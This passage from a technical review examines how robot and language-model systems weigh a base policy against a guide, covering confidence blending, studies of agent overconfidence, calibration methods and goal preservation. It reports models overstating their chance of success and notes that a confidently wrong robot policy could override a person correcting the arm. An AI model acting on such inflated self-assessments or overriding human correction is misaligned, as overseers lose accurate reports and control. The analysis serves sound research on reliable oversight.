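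### When blending becomes takeover

Gan and colleagues' own method, BlendIn, keeps the 0.4 threshold but mixes the two models' probabilities instead of replacing the token. The weight is

w = p_guide / (p_guide + p_base) + 0.1 × q, limited to at most 1

where p_guide and p_base are the probabilities that the two models give to their own favourite tokens, and q is the base model's probability for the guide's favourite. The system then writes the token with the highest probability in the mixture.

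Suppose the base model gives its top token a probability of 0.35, while the guide gives a different token 0.95. The first term of w is 0.95/1.30 = 0.73. If the base model gives the guide's token 0.10, the second term adds 0.01, so w = 0.74. In the mixture, the guide's token gets 0.74 × 0.95 + 0.26 × 0.10 = 73%, and the base model's top token gets at most 0.74 × 0.05 + 0.26 × 0.35 = 13%, so the system outputs the guide's token, as NUDGING would.

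The same thing happens whenever the guide is fairly sure. The hardest case for the guide is one where the base model's favourite has almost 0.4, the base model gives the guide's token nothing, and the guide gives all its remaining probability to the base model's favourite. If p is the guide's probability for its own favourite, that token still wins when

p² > p(1 − p) + 0.4²

which is true for any p above about 0.63. Above that level, the mixture always produces the guide's choice, at least when both models have the token in their vocabularies. BlendIn can therefore overrule a guide only when the guide's own confidence is low. It gives no protection against a guide that is confidently wrong, because nothing in the formula depends on how often either model has been right.

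This may be why BlendIn's scores are so close to those of NUDGING on the larger tests. The paper's headline improvement of up to 50% comes from Llama guiding Gemma on 100 XSTest items, where the score rose from 0.10 to 0.15, or five more answers. On the full test, the same pair scored 0.90 with both methods. Of the paper's nine comparisons on full test sets, six show no change to two decimal places, and three show gains of 0.01 or 0.02, which is 2% to 4% of the NUDGING score. The 95% confidence intervals are wider than these gains, and Gan and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements are not consistently significant.

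The paper's figures for BlendIn also disagree with one another:

| Guide, base model and test | One result | Another result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Gemma, XSTest | 0.15 (100 items) | 0.90 (full set) |
| Qwen, Llama, GSM8K (full set) | 0.29 (main comparison) | 0.12 (test of settings) |
| Qwen, Llama, TruthfulQA (full set) | 0.47 (main comparison) | 0.30 (test of settings) |
| Gemma, Gemma, XSTest | 0.14 (main comparison) | 0.10 (comparison with stricter filters) |

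The two XSTest results probably use different scoring, because a random sample of 100 items would almost never score 0.15 if the full set scored 0.90. In the 100-item results, the small guides alone score 0.94 and 0.96, but the large models with full safety training, which the paper treats as the upper limit, score about 0.15. This makes the 50% gain very hard to interpret.

The second and third rows matter more for arbitration. Both columns give results for the default settings on the full test set. If the lower figures are right, BlendIn did far worse than NUDGING, which scored 0.29 and 0.46 on the same two tests. It also did worse than a fixed even split, which scored 0.28 and 0.42 in the test of settings. If the higher figures are right, BlendIn roughly matched NUDGING. Neither set of figures shows that weighting by confidence helped much.

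### How well current models predict success

Results from BERT and one-billion-parameter guides are weak evidence about the confidence of larger models. The best recent measurements come mostly from work on software agents, where automatic tests can check each result.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models from late 2025 the same 100 programming tasks. After each attempt, a second copy of the model inspected the finished code and estimated the probability that it was correct, much as the verifier does on the cup task. The last column, calculated from the second, gives the Brier score of a judge that always states the model's actual success rate.

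| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of constant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

All three were badly overconfident, and none was much better than chance at telling good code from bad. The AUROC values are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks, but the gaps between estimated and actual success are too large to be due to sampling error.

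The models also tended to be wrong together. When they judged the tasks before any attempt, all three predicted the same outcome 87% of the time, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. So their agreement shouldn't count as three independent opinions.

Smaller models may be even more overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder one, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. The models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but their success rates fell further.

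Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested was overconfident. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would pass from those they would fail, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Claude models were an exception, improving from one generation to the next.

One of their experiments isolates the effect of overconfidence on otherwise sound decisions. They offered models a series of programming contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, chosen so that the model could complete half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. After eight contracts, every model still predicted success more than half the time, even though it had seen the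 results of those it accepted. But some, notably the Claude Sonnet models, learned to turn down more work, and their profits rose.

### Confidence during a task

An arbitration rule needs confidence at each step, so it matters how confidence changes during a task. Two studies of long programming tasks seem to disagree about this. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models after every action to estimate their chance of success, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went. Kaddour and colleagues asked at three points, and Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%. By the last point it was underconfident, since 27% of the attempts succeeded.

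The two studies differed in their questions as well as their models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent about its own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy to look for signs of confusion. A confidence threshold tuned with one question could therefore fail with another. The falling estimates also did little to help spot failures, because they fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones.

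A single average can hide these changes. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, followed agents built on four models for up to 50 steps. Pooling all the steps concealed overconfidence that appeared only late in the task. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. The paper also shows that well-calibrated steps don't guarantee a well-calibrated estimate for the whole task. For example, if each of two steps has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that both are right can be anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on how often their errors coincide.

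*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) judges a model's confidence by whether the task eventually succeeds, because a long task often has many good next steps. It tests a Qwen model with seven billion parameters on simulated household chores, a text game and online shopping. Before any special training, the model's stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.52, 0.58 and 0.46 on these tasks, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on the household chores was 0.42.

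The entropy of the model's tokens, the kind of signal that set w in the grid world, initially predicted success better than the model's stated confidence in all three settings. But after Hathidara trained the model to state its confidence more accurately, the AUROC of the entropy signal fell below chance, to 0.40 in the text game and 0.43 in shopping. The model now tended to be more certain of its tokens in failed attempts than in successful ones, so setting w = 1 − entropy would tend to give such a guide more control in the attempts that fail. An entropy weight that works for one version of a model therefore needs checking again after further training.

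### Confidence in robots

There is less evidence for robots. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) found that the confidence of vision-language-action models did not match their success rates. They describe the work as the first study of calibration in such models.

*CalVLA* (2026) suggests that a likely cause is training on demonstrations, which teaches a VLA to predict the movement a person would make next but not whether the attempt will succeed. The paper warns that a robot can therefore keep producing confident actions after it has missed its grasp. On the cup task, the arm could carry an empty gripper to the bin as confidently as if it held the cup. If a rule gives control to the more confident source, this policy could override a person trying to bring the arm back.

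A vision-language model monitoring the arm might detect the missed grasp, but such models make basic errors too. *RoboReward* (2026) had them rate the progress of each attempt in videos of robots on a scale with a maximum of five. GPT-5's ratings were off by 0.81 points on average, and those of the newer GPT-5.2 by 0.89. *RoboReward* also shows two attempts to open a drawer, rated by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics. The model gave five to an attempt in which the robot missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and two to one in which the robot opened the drawer. Rescaling the ratings wouldn't fix this error, because the failed attempt would still score higher than the successful one.

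## Correcting, checking or bypassing stated confidence

A system can deal with a badly calibrated guide in three ways. It can correct the guide's stated confidence using cases where the right answer is known. It can ignore the stated confidence and check how often the guide has been right. Or it can bypass confidence by limiting the guide's share of control or judging each action on its likely result.

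### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for neural networks. It raises each of a source's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one:

p_new(option) = p(option)^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all options)

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) sets out the usual way to choose T, which is to minimise

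−Σᵢ log p_new(right answer in case i)

over a set of labelled cases. For the guide that always said 95% and was right six times out of ten, the best T is ln 19 / ln 1.5, or about 7.3, which turns 95% into 60%. Suppose this guide names the dirty bin while the policy gives the clean bin 80%. Multiplying the probabilities gives the dirty bin 83% before the correction and 27% after it, so the policy now prevails.

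Temperature scaling never changes which option the source ranks first. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that it is the only method with this property in a broad family of linear corrections. Keeping the same top option preserves the source's accuracy but limits how much the correction can fix. For the earlier guide, whose stated confidence was 99% when it was right and 89% when it was wrong, the best temperature is about 3.3, which lowers these figures to 80% and 65%. The second figure should be zero, but with two options no temperature can lower confidence in the top-ranked option below 50%.

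Histogram binning, another method that Guo and colleagues review, can do this. It sorts cases into bands of stated confidence and replaces each confidence with the accuracy in its band. With ten equal bands, 99% becomes 100% and 89% becomes 0%. But it has to estimate a separate accuracy for each band, and four cases are far too few to justify a 0%.

With only two options, temperature scaling also keeps cases in the same order of confidence, so discrimination stays the same. With three or more, the order can change. For example, a source that gives 60%, 20% and 20% in one case and 55%, 44% and 1% in another is more confident in the first. At T = 2, its top probabilities become 46% and 49%, so it is more confident in the second.

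Small calibration sets are particularly risky. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the guide makes no mistakes on the labelled cases, the best temperature is zero, which turns every confidence into 100%. A guide that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting ten labelled cases in a row right. As a safeguard, Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping the temperature at 1 or above.

The correction also goes out of date. Guo and colleagues assume that the labelled cases and later cases come from the same distribution. Mattei and Loureiro note that language models tend to be fairly well calibrated after their initial training, but that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning disturb this calibration. A temperature fitted to one version of a guide may therefore be wrong for the next version.

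### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't try to repair the probabilities. It uses them to build a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate:

1. Collect N labelled cases and choose an acceptable error rate ε.
2. Give each case a score of one minus the probability that the source gave to the right option.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q̂.
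4. In a new case, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂.

Suppose there are nine labelled cases and the target is 80%. The guide gave the right option probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10. Subtracting each from 1 gives scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, q̂ is the eighth-smallest score, 0.60, and the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.40.

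| Clean bin | Dirty bin | None of the above | Resulting set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 25% | 5% | Clean |
| 48% | 45% | 7% | Clean, dirty |
| 10% | 5% | 85% | None of the above |
| 38% | 36% | 26% | Empty |

The method works because a new case of the same kind is equally likely to land in any of the ten positions relative to the nine old scores. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of scoring no higher than the eighth-lowest, in which case the set includes the right option. This holds even if the guide's probabilities are inaccurate. A set can be empty, as in the last row, so a designer has to decide what the robot does then. Asking the user is a sensible choice.

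The quality of the guide's confidence still affects how useful the sets are. The guide that is always 95% confident gave the right bin 95% on six of its ten cases and 5% on the other four. With an 80% target, q̂ is the ninth score, 0.95, so the robot keeps any option with at least 5%. Every set therefore contains both bins, and the robot asks every time. Conformal prediction prevents the guide's overconfidence from doing damage, but it can't make the guide's confidence more informative.

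High targets also need more data. A 99% target requires at least 99 labelled cases, because with fewer, the position in step 3 is past the end of the list.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applied this idea to robot planning with a method called KnowNo. A language model proposes several next steps, and conformal prediction narrows them down. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help. For example, a robot told to put a bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls should ask which one.

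### Acting, asking or requesting a correction

Yuan and colleagues point out that KnowNo assumes the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses. But in 10 of 40 calibration cases with clear instructions, none of their cup policy's proposals put the cup where the user wanted it. Their method, Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering (UPS), therefore has to detect both when the robot doesn't know what the user wants and when it can't do it.

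The policy proposes ten movements, and the verifier judges descriptions of their predicted outcomes. Short movements look much the same whichever bin they lead to, so the system predicts a whole stage of the task, such as grasping or placing, before the verifier judges the outcome. To do this, it predicts the camera images after a short movement, lets the policy continue from those images, and repeats until the stage is complete. The system then merges descriptions that mean the same thing and adds "none of the above" to the list.

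The verifier then gives each option a probability. Asking for these probabilities directly produced overconfident answers, so Yuan and colleagues split the question into parts. The verifier lists what the user might want, estimates how likely each intention is, and then judges the options separately for each intention:

P(option) = Σ P(option | intention) × P(intention | instruction)

Suppose the instruction is "put the cup in a bin" and all ten proposals go to the clean bin. If queried directly, the verifier might give that outcome 95%, since it is the only one proposed. With the split, it gives each bin a 50% chance of being the one the user wants. If the user wants the dirty bin, the right option is "none of the above". If the verifier gives the right option 95% in each case, the clean bin and "none of the above" each get 50% overall.

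Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a set, which determines what the robot does:

- If the set contains one proposed outcome, the robot carries it out.
- If it contains several options, the robot asks the user a question, rewrites the instruction to include the answer, and runs the verifier again.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over and correct the movement.

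The system uses the corrections to train a small extra network that adjusts the base policy's actions. It then recalibrates the verifier, because the policy's proposals have changed.

When several options are right, KnowNo bases its score on the highest of their probabilities, which guarantees only that the set contains at least one of them. UPS uses the lowest, so that the set contains all of them and the robot doesn't guess between two bins. UPS also gives each whole task the score of its worst verifier call. The cup task has one call for grasping and one for placing. If each had its own 85% guarantee, both might be right only 70% of the time. Scoring the whole task gives an 85% guarantee that both are right.

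### What calibration added on the cup task

The calibration set contained 80 pairs of a starting scene and an instruction, half of them clear and half ambiguous. The target was 85%, so q̂ was the 69th of the 80 scores. The test had 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions.

Forewarn, the uncalibrated verifier in this comparison, picks the option it ranks highest. It produced the gains described earlier, 45 percentage points over the base policy on clear instructions and 15 on ambiguous ones. The table also shows how often each method acted and failed, based on the breakdown in Yuan and colleagues' appendix. In the remaining trials, the robot asked for help.

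| Method | Clear: success | Clear: acted and failed | Ambiguous: success | Ambiguous: acted and failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 35% | 65% | 35% | 65% |
| Forewarn | 80% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| UPS with questions | 85% | 5% | 65% | 10% |
| UPS after learning from corrections | 90% | 10% | 80% | 20% |

Calibration and questions together raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points, or three more successes in 20 trials. The drop in failed actions was larger, from eight to two. On clear instructions, the results were almost the same. If a justified request for help counts as a good outcome, Forewarn and UPS both did well in 90% of clear trials, but in ambiguous trials UPS did well in 90% and Forewarn in 50%. Forewarn couldn't ask questions, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of calibration from the benefit of asking.

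Learning from corrections raised success again, but failed actions increased from three to six across the 40 trials. The robot also stopped asking for help on this task. These numbers are too small to show that the retrained system was overconfident, but that possibility would be worth testing.

Results were similar on a harder task, inserting a block into a hole, where success on ambiguous instructions was 40% with Forewarn and 55% with UPS. In a simulated task with a nut and a peg, UPS reached 55%, but the paper gives Forewarn's result as 25% in one place and 0% in another. On clear instructions in the simulation, UPS did slightly worse than Forewarn (60% against 65%).

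UPS also had a lower intervention rate, the share of time steps in which a person controlled the robot, while collecting corrections. HG-DAgger lets the person decide when to step in, and EnsembleDAgger prompts the person to step in when several copies of the policy disagree.

| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Block | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
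| Nut and peg (simulated) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

These rates make UPS look slightly better than it is, because they count a question to the user as a single time step, however long the user takes to answer. But they also leave out the constant human supervision that HG-DAgger requires.

### What the guarantee assumes

The UPS theorem guarantees that the set will contain every right option at least 85% of the time, assuming that the predicted images match what would really happen and that the descriptions are correct. If the prediction network predicts that the cup will land upright when it would really tip over, the verifier chooses from a list that contains a false description. The set can then contain the "right" description even though the robot spills the cup. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and suggest including the prediction network's own uncertainty in future work.

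The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases, and the mix of cases can matter as much as their content. All but three of the 40 calibration cases with clear instructions scored below 0.5. If the researchers had calibrated on these 40 alone, q̂ would have been below 0.5 and the robot would have kept only options with more than 50% confidence. Two options can't both exceed 50%, so the robot would never have asked a question. A household that gives far fewer or far more vague instructions than the researchers did would not get the rate the researchers chose.

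The hardware tests took their instructions from the list the researchers had used for calibration, although the policy's proposals were new. These tests therefore provide little evidence about unfamiliar wording. The simulated test did use new instructions.

The 85% is also an average, so coverage could be 95% on clear instructions and 75% on ambiguous ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage in each individual case without assumptions about the data. The 85% is an average over possible calibration sets too, and with 80 cases, the true coverage for any one set typically differs from 85% by about four percentage points.

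Yuan and colleagues take the final success rate on the cup task, 85% over both kinds of instruction, as support for their theorem. This tests the theorem only loosely, because the theorem is about which options the set contains, and a robot can choose the right option and still drop the cup. With 34 successes in 40 trials, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 93%.

The researchers also tried using the verifier's raw token probabilities as the source of confidence, softened with a temperature of 4. These were so skewed towards certain options that other valid ones rarely entered the set. When the researchers lowered the threshold enough to include them, the robot asked too many questions about clear instructions. Changing the temperature cannot remove this bias because it leaves the ranking of the options unchanged.

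### Checking the track record

A system that learns the right answer after each task can skip stated confidence and weight the sources by their mistakes. Exponential weighting is the standard method. Let the loss on each task be 0 if a source was right and 1 if it was wrong, with values in between for partial errors. If L is a source's total loss so far, the guidance weight is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(η(L_guide − L_policy)))

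The robot follows the guide with probability w and the policy otherwise. The number η sets how quickly w reacts. At the start both totals are zero, so w = 0.5.

Suppose the policy is right 80% of the time and the guide 60%. With η = 0.24 and losses at their average rates, w falls to 0.28 after 20 tasks, 0.08 after 50 and under 0.01 after 100. These values are the same whether the guide states 95% or 99.9% confidence on every task.

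The method comes with a bound on how much worse the robot can do than its best source. With n sources, give each one the weight e^(−ηL) and let Z be the sum of the weights. Z starts at n. It can never fall below the best source's own weight, so after M tasks

ln Z ≥ −η × L_best

Each task also lowers ln Z by at least η times the robot's expected loss, minus a small correction of η²/8. Putting the two together gives

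robot's expected loss ≤ L_best + (ln n)/η + ηM/8

The regret is the difference between the robot's loss and L_best. The best choice of η is √(8 ln n / M), which limits the regret to √(M ln n / 2). With two sources and 100 tasks, η is 0.24 and the robot makes at most 5.9 more mistakes on average than the better source. Over 1,000 tasks, the limit is 18.6, or fewer than two extra mistakes per hundred tasks.

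The bound holds for any sequence of losses, even if the sources' errors are correlated and their claims are wildly wrong. But it compares the robot only with the best single source. A blend of both could do better than either, as in the averaging example, and exponential weighting isn't guaranteed to find it.

The method has to score both sources, including the one the robot didn't follow. With two bins, the system can score both suggestions once the user says which bin was right. Movements are harder to score, because if the robot passes the bottle on the left, nobody learns whether the guide's route on the right would have worked. A version of the method for this situation has to keep trying both sources, and its usual bound for two sources and 100 tasks is about 17 extra mistakes instead of 6.

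The robot also has to make some mistakes in order to learn from them. In the example with the 80% policy and the 60% guide, it makes about three more mistakes over 100 tasks than it would by always following the policy, most of them early on. These extra mistakes matter little if each one means moving a cup to the other bin, but they matter a lot if one means breaking something. Starting with a lower w reduces the early mistakes when the guide is bad but delays the benefit when it is good.

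A long record can make w slow to adapt when conditions change. Suppose the guide is right 80% of the time and the policy 60% for 100 tasks, so the guide makes 20 fewer mistakes. Then someone knocks the guide's camera and its accuracy drops to 40%. Its lead now shrinks by 0.2 mistakes per task, so w stays above 0.5 for another 100 tasks. Giving old mistakes less weight speeds up the reaction but makes the estimate noisier. Keeping separate records for different situations, such as open space and contact, would also help, but each would fill more slowly.

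### Capping the guidance weight

A cap needs no labelled cases and no record. The designer sets a maximum c and the system replaces w with the smaller of w and c. In a linear blend, the executed action equals the policy's action plus w times the difference between the two sources, so

distance from policy's action ≤ c × distance between the two sources

If c = 0.2 and the guide points 30 cm away from the policy's target, the arm moves at most 6 cm off that target, whatever confidence the guide states.

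Staying close to the policy doesn't guarantee a better result than the policy. In the averaging example, where the policy's variance B is 1 and the guide's variance G is 4, the blend is worse than the policy alone once w exceeds 0.4, which is twice the best weight. A cap of 0.4 would therefore rule out harm on average. But choosing that cap requires knowing how bad the guide can be, and if the guide can be arbitrarily bad, the only safe cap is zero.

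The cap also reduces the benefit of a good guide. If the variances are swapped, so that the guide is the better source, the best blend has an error of 0.8. A cap of 0.4 raises the error to 1.6, which is still much lower than the policy's own error of 4.

When the robot mixes probabilities and picks the likelier of two bins, a cap has a useful side effect. Suppose the policy gives its favourite bin probability p and the guide is completely certain of the other bin. The guide gets its way only if

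c > (2p − 1) / (2p)

If the policy is 55% sure, any cap above 0.09 lets the guide overrule it. If it is 80% sure, the cap must be above 0.375. A cap of 0.3 therefore lets the guide settle doubtful cases but not overturn the policy's more confident choices.

But p is the policy's own stated confidence, which may be too high. If p is 99%, the guide can change the policy's choice only if the cap is above 0.495, so a cap of 0.3 would stop even a perfect guide from correcting it. Capping the guide therefore limits the harm an overconfident guide can do, but it also makes an overconfident policy harder to correct. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* caps the policy's share of control instead, so the person always keeps at least 20%.

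A cap on each step doesn't limit the total effect either. If a guide shifts the arm by 0.2 cm per step in the same direction and the policy doesn't correct for it, the arm is 10 cm off course after 50 steps.

### Intervening only when it improves the outcome

Another way to bypass confidence is to compare the likely results of the two actions. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, did this for a person steering with help from a learned policy. IDA stands for Interventional Diffusion Assistance. The person normally has full control, so w = 1. The policy takes over, with w = 0, only if

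Q(policy's action, g) > Q(person's action, g) for every possible goal g

Here Q is the estimated total future reward from taking an action now and then acting as an expert would. The rule doesn't need to know or guess the person's goal. On the cup task, it would let the person steer toward either bin, since each direction is best for one of the bins. It would step in if the person were about to drive the cup into the table, which is bad whichever bin they want.

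To obtain Q, the researchers trained an expert by trial and error in a simulator. They then trained the assisting policy on the expert's demonstrations, with the goals removed.

Eight people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a rocket between two flags. They succeeded in 14.0% of attempts alone, 68.2% with an assistant that adjusted every action, and 91.7% with IDA. The constant assistant led to fewer crashes than IDA (3.6% against 8.2%), but it often kept the rocket from landing, and 13.8% of attempts ran out of time. Participants also felt more in control with IDA.

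McMahan and colleagues prove that IDA does at least as well as a near-perfect person acting alone, and at least as well as the assistant when the person is very poor. The proof assumes the expert's Q is correct, but in practice Q is another learned estimate and can be wrong in the same way as stated confidence. If the person's action is really worth 8 and the policy's is worth 5, but the system estimates the policy's action at 9, the policy takes over and makes things worse, even though no stated confidence was involved. McMahan and colleagues found that their first estimates of Q were poor in states the expert hadn't seen in training, and they had to start training from random positions to improve them.

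Requiring a margin before intervening gives some protection. If no estimate is off by more than e, an intervention can lose at most 2e, so every intervention with an estimated gain of more than 2e will help. But finding e again requires cases with known outcomes, and an e measured in familiar states may be too small for unfamiliar ones.

Another problem with this rule is that its Q assumes an expert takes over after the current action, when in fact the person does. An expert might easily recover from a steep descent that a beginner would turn into a crash, so the system could rate the descent as acceptable and step in too late.

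The more proposals the system compares, the more likely it is to choose one because of an error in its estimate. If ten proposals are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be too high by about 1.5 on average.

Zhang and Shah (2026), in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, compared V-GPS, a learned value function, with a more direct check. A vision-language model looks at the scene once and draws the path the gripper should follow. The policy then proposes five short movements at a time, and the robot executes the one that stays closest to the path. The method raised success by an average of 12.6% in simulation and 35% on real robots, and it did better than V-GPS on all the real tasks.

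That is evidence against only one value function. The drawn path can also be wrong. The model draws it only at the start, so if someone moves the cup halfway through, the path becomes useless, but the robot would still choose the movement that follows it best. Zhang and Shah acknowledge this weakness, and also that the method can't find a good action if the policy never proposes one.

### Choosing between the methods

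The methods differ most in the data they need and in how they fail when conditions change.

| Method | Data needed | Demands on the user | When conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Labelled cases | None while running | Stays wrong until someone refits it |
| Conformal prediction | Labelled cases, at least 99 for a 99% target | Questions whenever the set has several options | Loses its guarantee, possibly without any warning |
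| Exponential weighting | The right answer after every task | Regular feedback, plus some early mistakes | Adapts, but slowly after a long record |
| Cap on w | None, or a limit on the guide's error to rule out harm | None | Keeps the action close to the policy's |
| Value-based intervention | A simulator or many recorded attempts | None while running | Fails where the value estimate is wrong |

Asking the user questions is worthwhile only when mistakes are serious enough. If a question takes the user five seconds to answer and a cup in the wrong bin takes a minute to fix, asking saves time when the chance of a mistake is above 5/60, or about 8%. Conformal prediction doesn't include this calculation. The system asks as often as it must to meet its target, so the designer has to choose a target that suits the task. Monte Carlo dropout needs neither labels nor questions, but it can't detect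 a mistake that the guide makes on every pass.

A designer can also combine these methods. A new guide could start with a low cap while the system records its advice. After a few dozen tasks with known answers, that record could supply the labelled cases for fitting a temperature or a conformal threshold, and the designer could raise the cap if the guide's advice had proved reliable. The answers UPS collects from users could also serve as labels, but they would come mostly from ambiguous cases and so would skew the calibration set.

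The cap's bound holds however the guide changes, because it follows from arithmetic and not from past cases. The regret bound of exponential weighting also holds under such changes, but it limits only the total loss over many tasks, while the cap applies to every action. But the cap only keeps the robot close to its policy. If someone swaps the clean and dirty bins, a policy that learned their old positions will carry the cup to the wrong bin, and the cap will limit how far a guide with the new positions can correct it.

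## Whether the original goal is preserved

Goal preservation means that the agent still achieves its original goal after guidance has altered its actions. Capping the guidance weight w keeps the arm's movements close to what its policy would have done, but even a small change can put the cup in a different bin from the one the user wanted. The cup can also reach the right bin after a large change in movement.

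Preserving the original goal is easy to confuse with staying close to the policy's actions, keeping its skills (such as a clean grasp) or satisfying safety constraints (such as avoiding collisions). Suppose the user wants the cup in the clean bin, and the policy alone would have taken it there, passing the bottle on the left.

| What the arm does under guidance | Close to the policy's path | Skills intact | Safe | Goal achieved |
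|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the bottle on the right, then uses the clean bin | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sets the cup down gently, just short of the clean bin | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Puts the cup neatly in the dirty bin | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fumbles the cup, knocks the bottle over, then uses the clean bin | No | No | No | Yes |

Smoothly delivering an object to the wrong bin is probably the hardest failure to notice, because the movement itself looks correct. Confident but mistaken guidance also tends to produce this kind of failure.

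### Whose goal counts

The "original goal" could be the user's, the one the policy learned in training, or the one the guide infers. On the cup task, training doesn't identify a single goal, because the demonstrations covered both bins. The guide's inference can't be the standard either, because a guide that misinterpreted the instruction and overrode the policy in every conflict would get a perfect score.

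That leaves the user's goal, which researchers have to record before the trial and without relying on the guide. If the user changes their mind, the new goal replaces the old one, and following the new goal is not a failure. The goal from training is a sensible default only when the user hasn't specified one.

A result can reverse depending on which goal is used to judge it. In *VG-Steer*, Bucker, Anantharam and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language-action model (VLA) on 28 demonstrations of putting cables in a bag, then asked it to bag a spoon that lay near a cable and a banana. Without guidance, the arm went for the cable in half of these trials, which was right by its training goal but wrong by the user's.

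### "Move left"

Suppose the arm is carrying the cup to the clean bin, the bottle is straight ahead, and the dirty bin is off to the left. The user says "move left". This may mean "avoid that bottle", in which case the goal is still the clean bin, or "use the other bin". The arm's first few centimetres of movement are the same either way, so goal preservation has to be judged by whether the cup ends up where the user meant it to go.

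A guide can be 98% confident that the user said "left" without having any information about why. If the system treats that 98% as confidence that the user's goal is the dirty bin, the guide becomes overconfident about the goal, even though it recognized the word correctly. Asking the user a clarifying question would settle which goal they meant.

The policy can also miss the original goal when it obeys the command correctly. After a detour to the left, meant only to avoid the bottle, the dirty bin is closer, and the cup policy, which takes no instruction, may carry the cup there.

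Chan and Kao (2026), in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, tested commands like this on a VLA that outputs its movements as tokens. They told it to put a block in a bowl, with one block on each of four sides. They then converted a one-second push in one direction into tokens and used them to replace the VLA's first few. By design, a push to the left meant "take the block on the left".

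| Tokens replaced | Took the intended block | Straight-line distance ÷ distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.56 |

Giving the user control of more than two tokens only made the path less direct. Chan and Kao also tried replacing two later tokens, which encode finer details of the movement. The arm still put a block in the bowl, but less often the intended one. A score based only on whether a block reached the bowl would not have shown this difference.

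### Guidance during generation

Du and Song (2025), in *DynaGuide*, add guidance while a diffusion policy is still generating its movement. The user supplies images of desired outcomes and, optionally, of undesired ones. At each step from noise to finished movement, the system does the following:

1. The base policy estimates the noise ε in the current version of the movement.
2. A separate network predicts how the scene will look afterwards. The prediction gets a score d, which is higher the more it resembles the desired images and the less it resembles the undesired ones.
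3. The system computes the gradient ∇d, the change to the movement that would raise the score fastest.
4. It adjusts the noise estimate with the formula below and removes some of the noise.

ε_new = ε − s × √(1 − ᾱ) × ∇d

The number s sets the strength of the guidance. The term ᾱ is close to 0 when the movement is mostly noise and close to 1 when it is nearly finished, so the formula gives guidance more weight early on, when the movement could still go to either bin. Du and Song show this in a simple two-dimensional test where the policy pulled towards a yellow square and the guidance towards a blue one. The two pulled in different directions during the early steps, then in the same direction once the movement pointed at the blue square.

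A flow policy predicts a velocity v instead of noise, and guidance adds a multiple of the gradient to v. In both cases, the guidance strength s is not a share like w. Setting s to 0 has the same effect as setting w to 0, but no value of s gives the guidance full control, because the policy contributes to every step.

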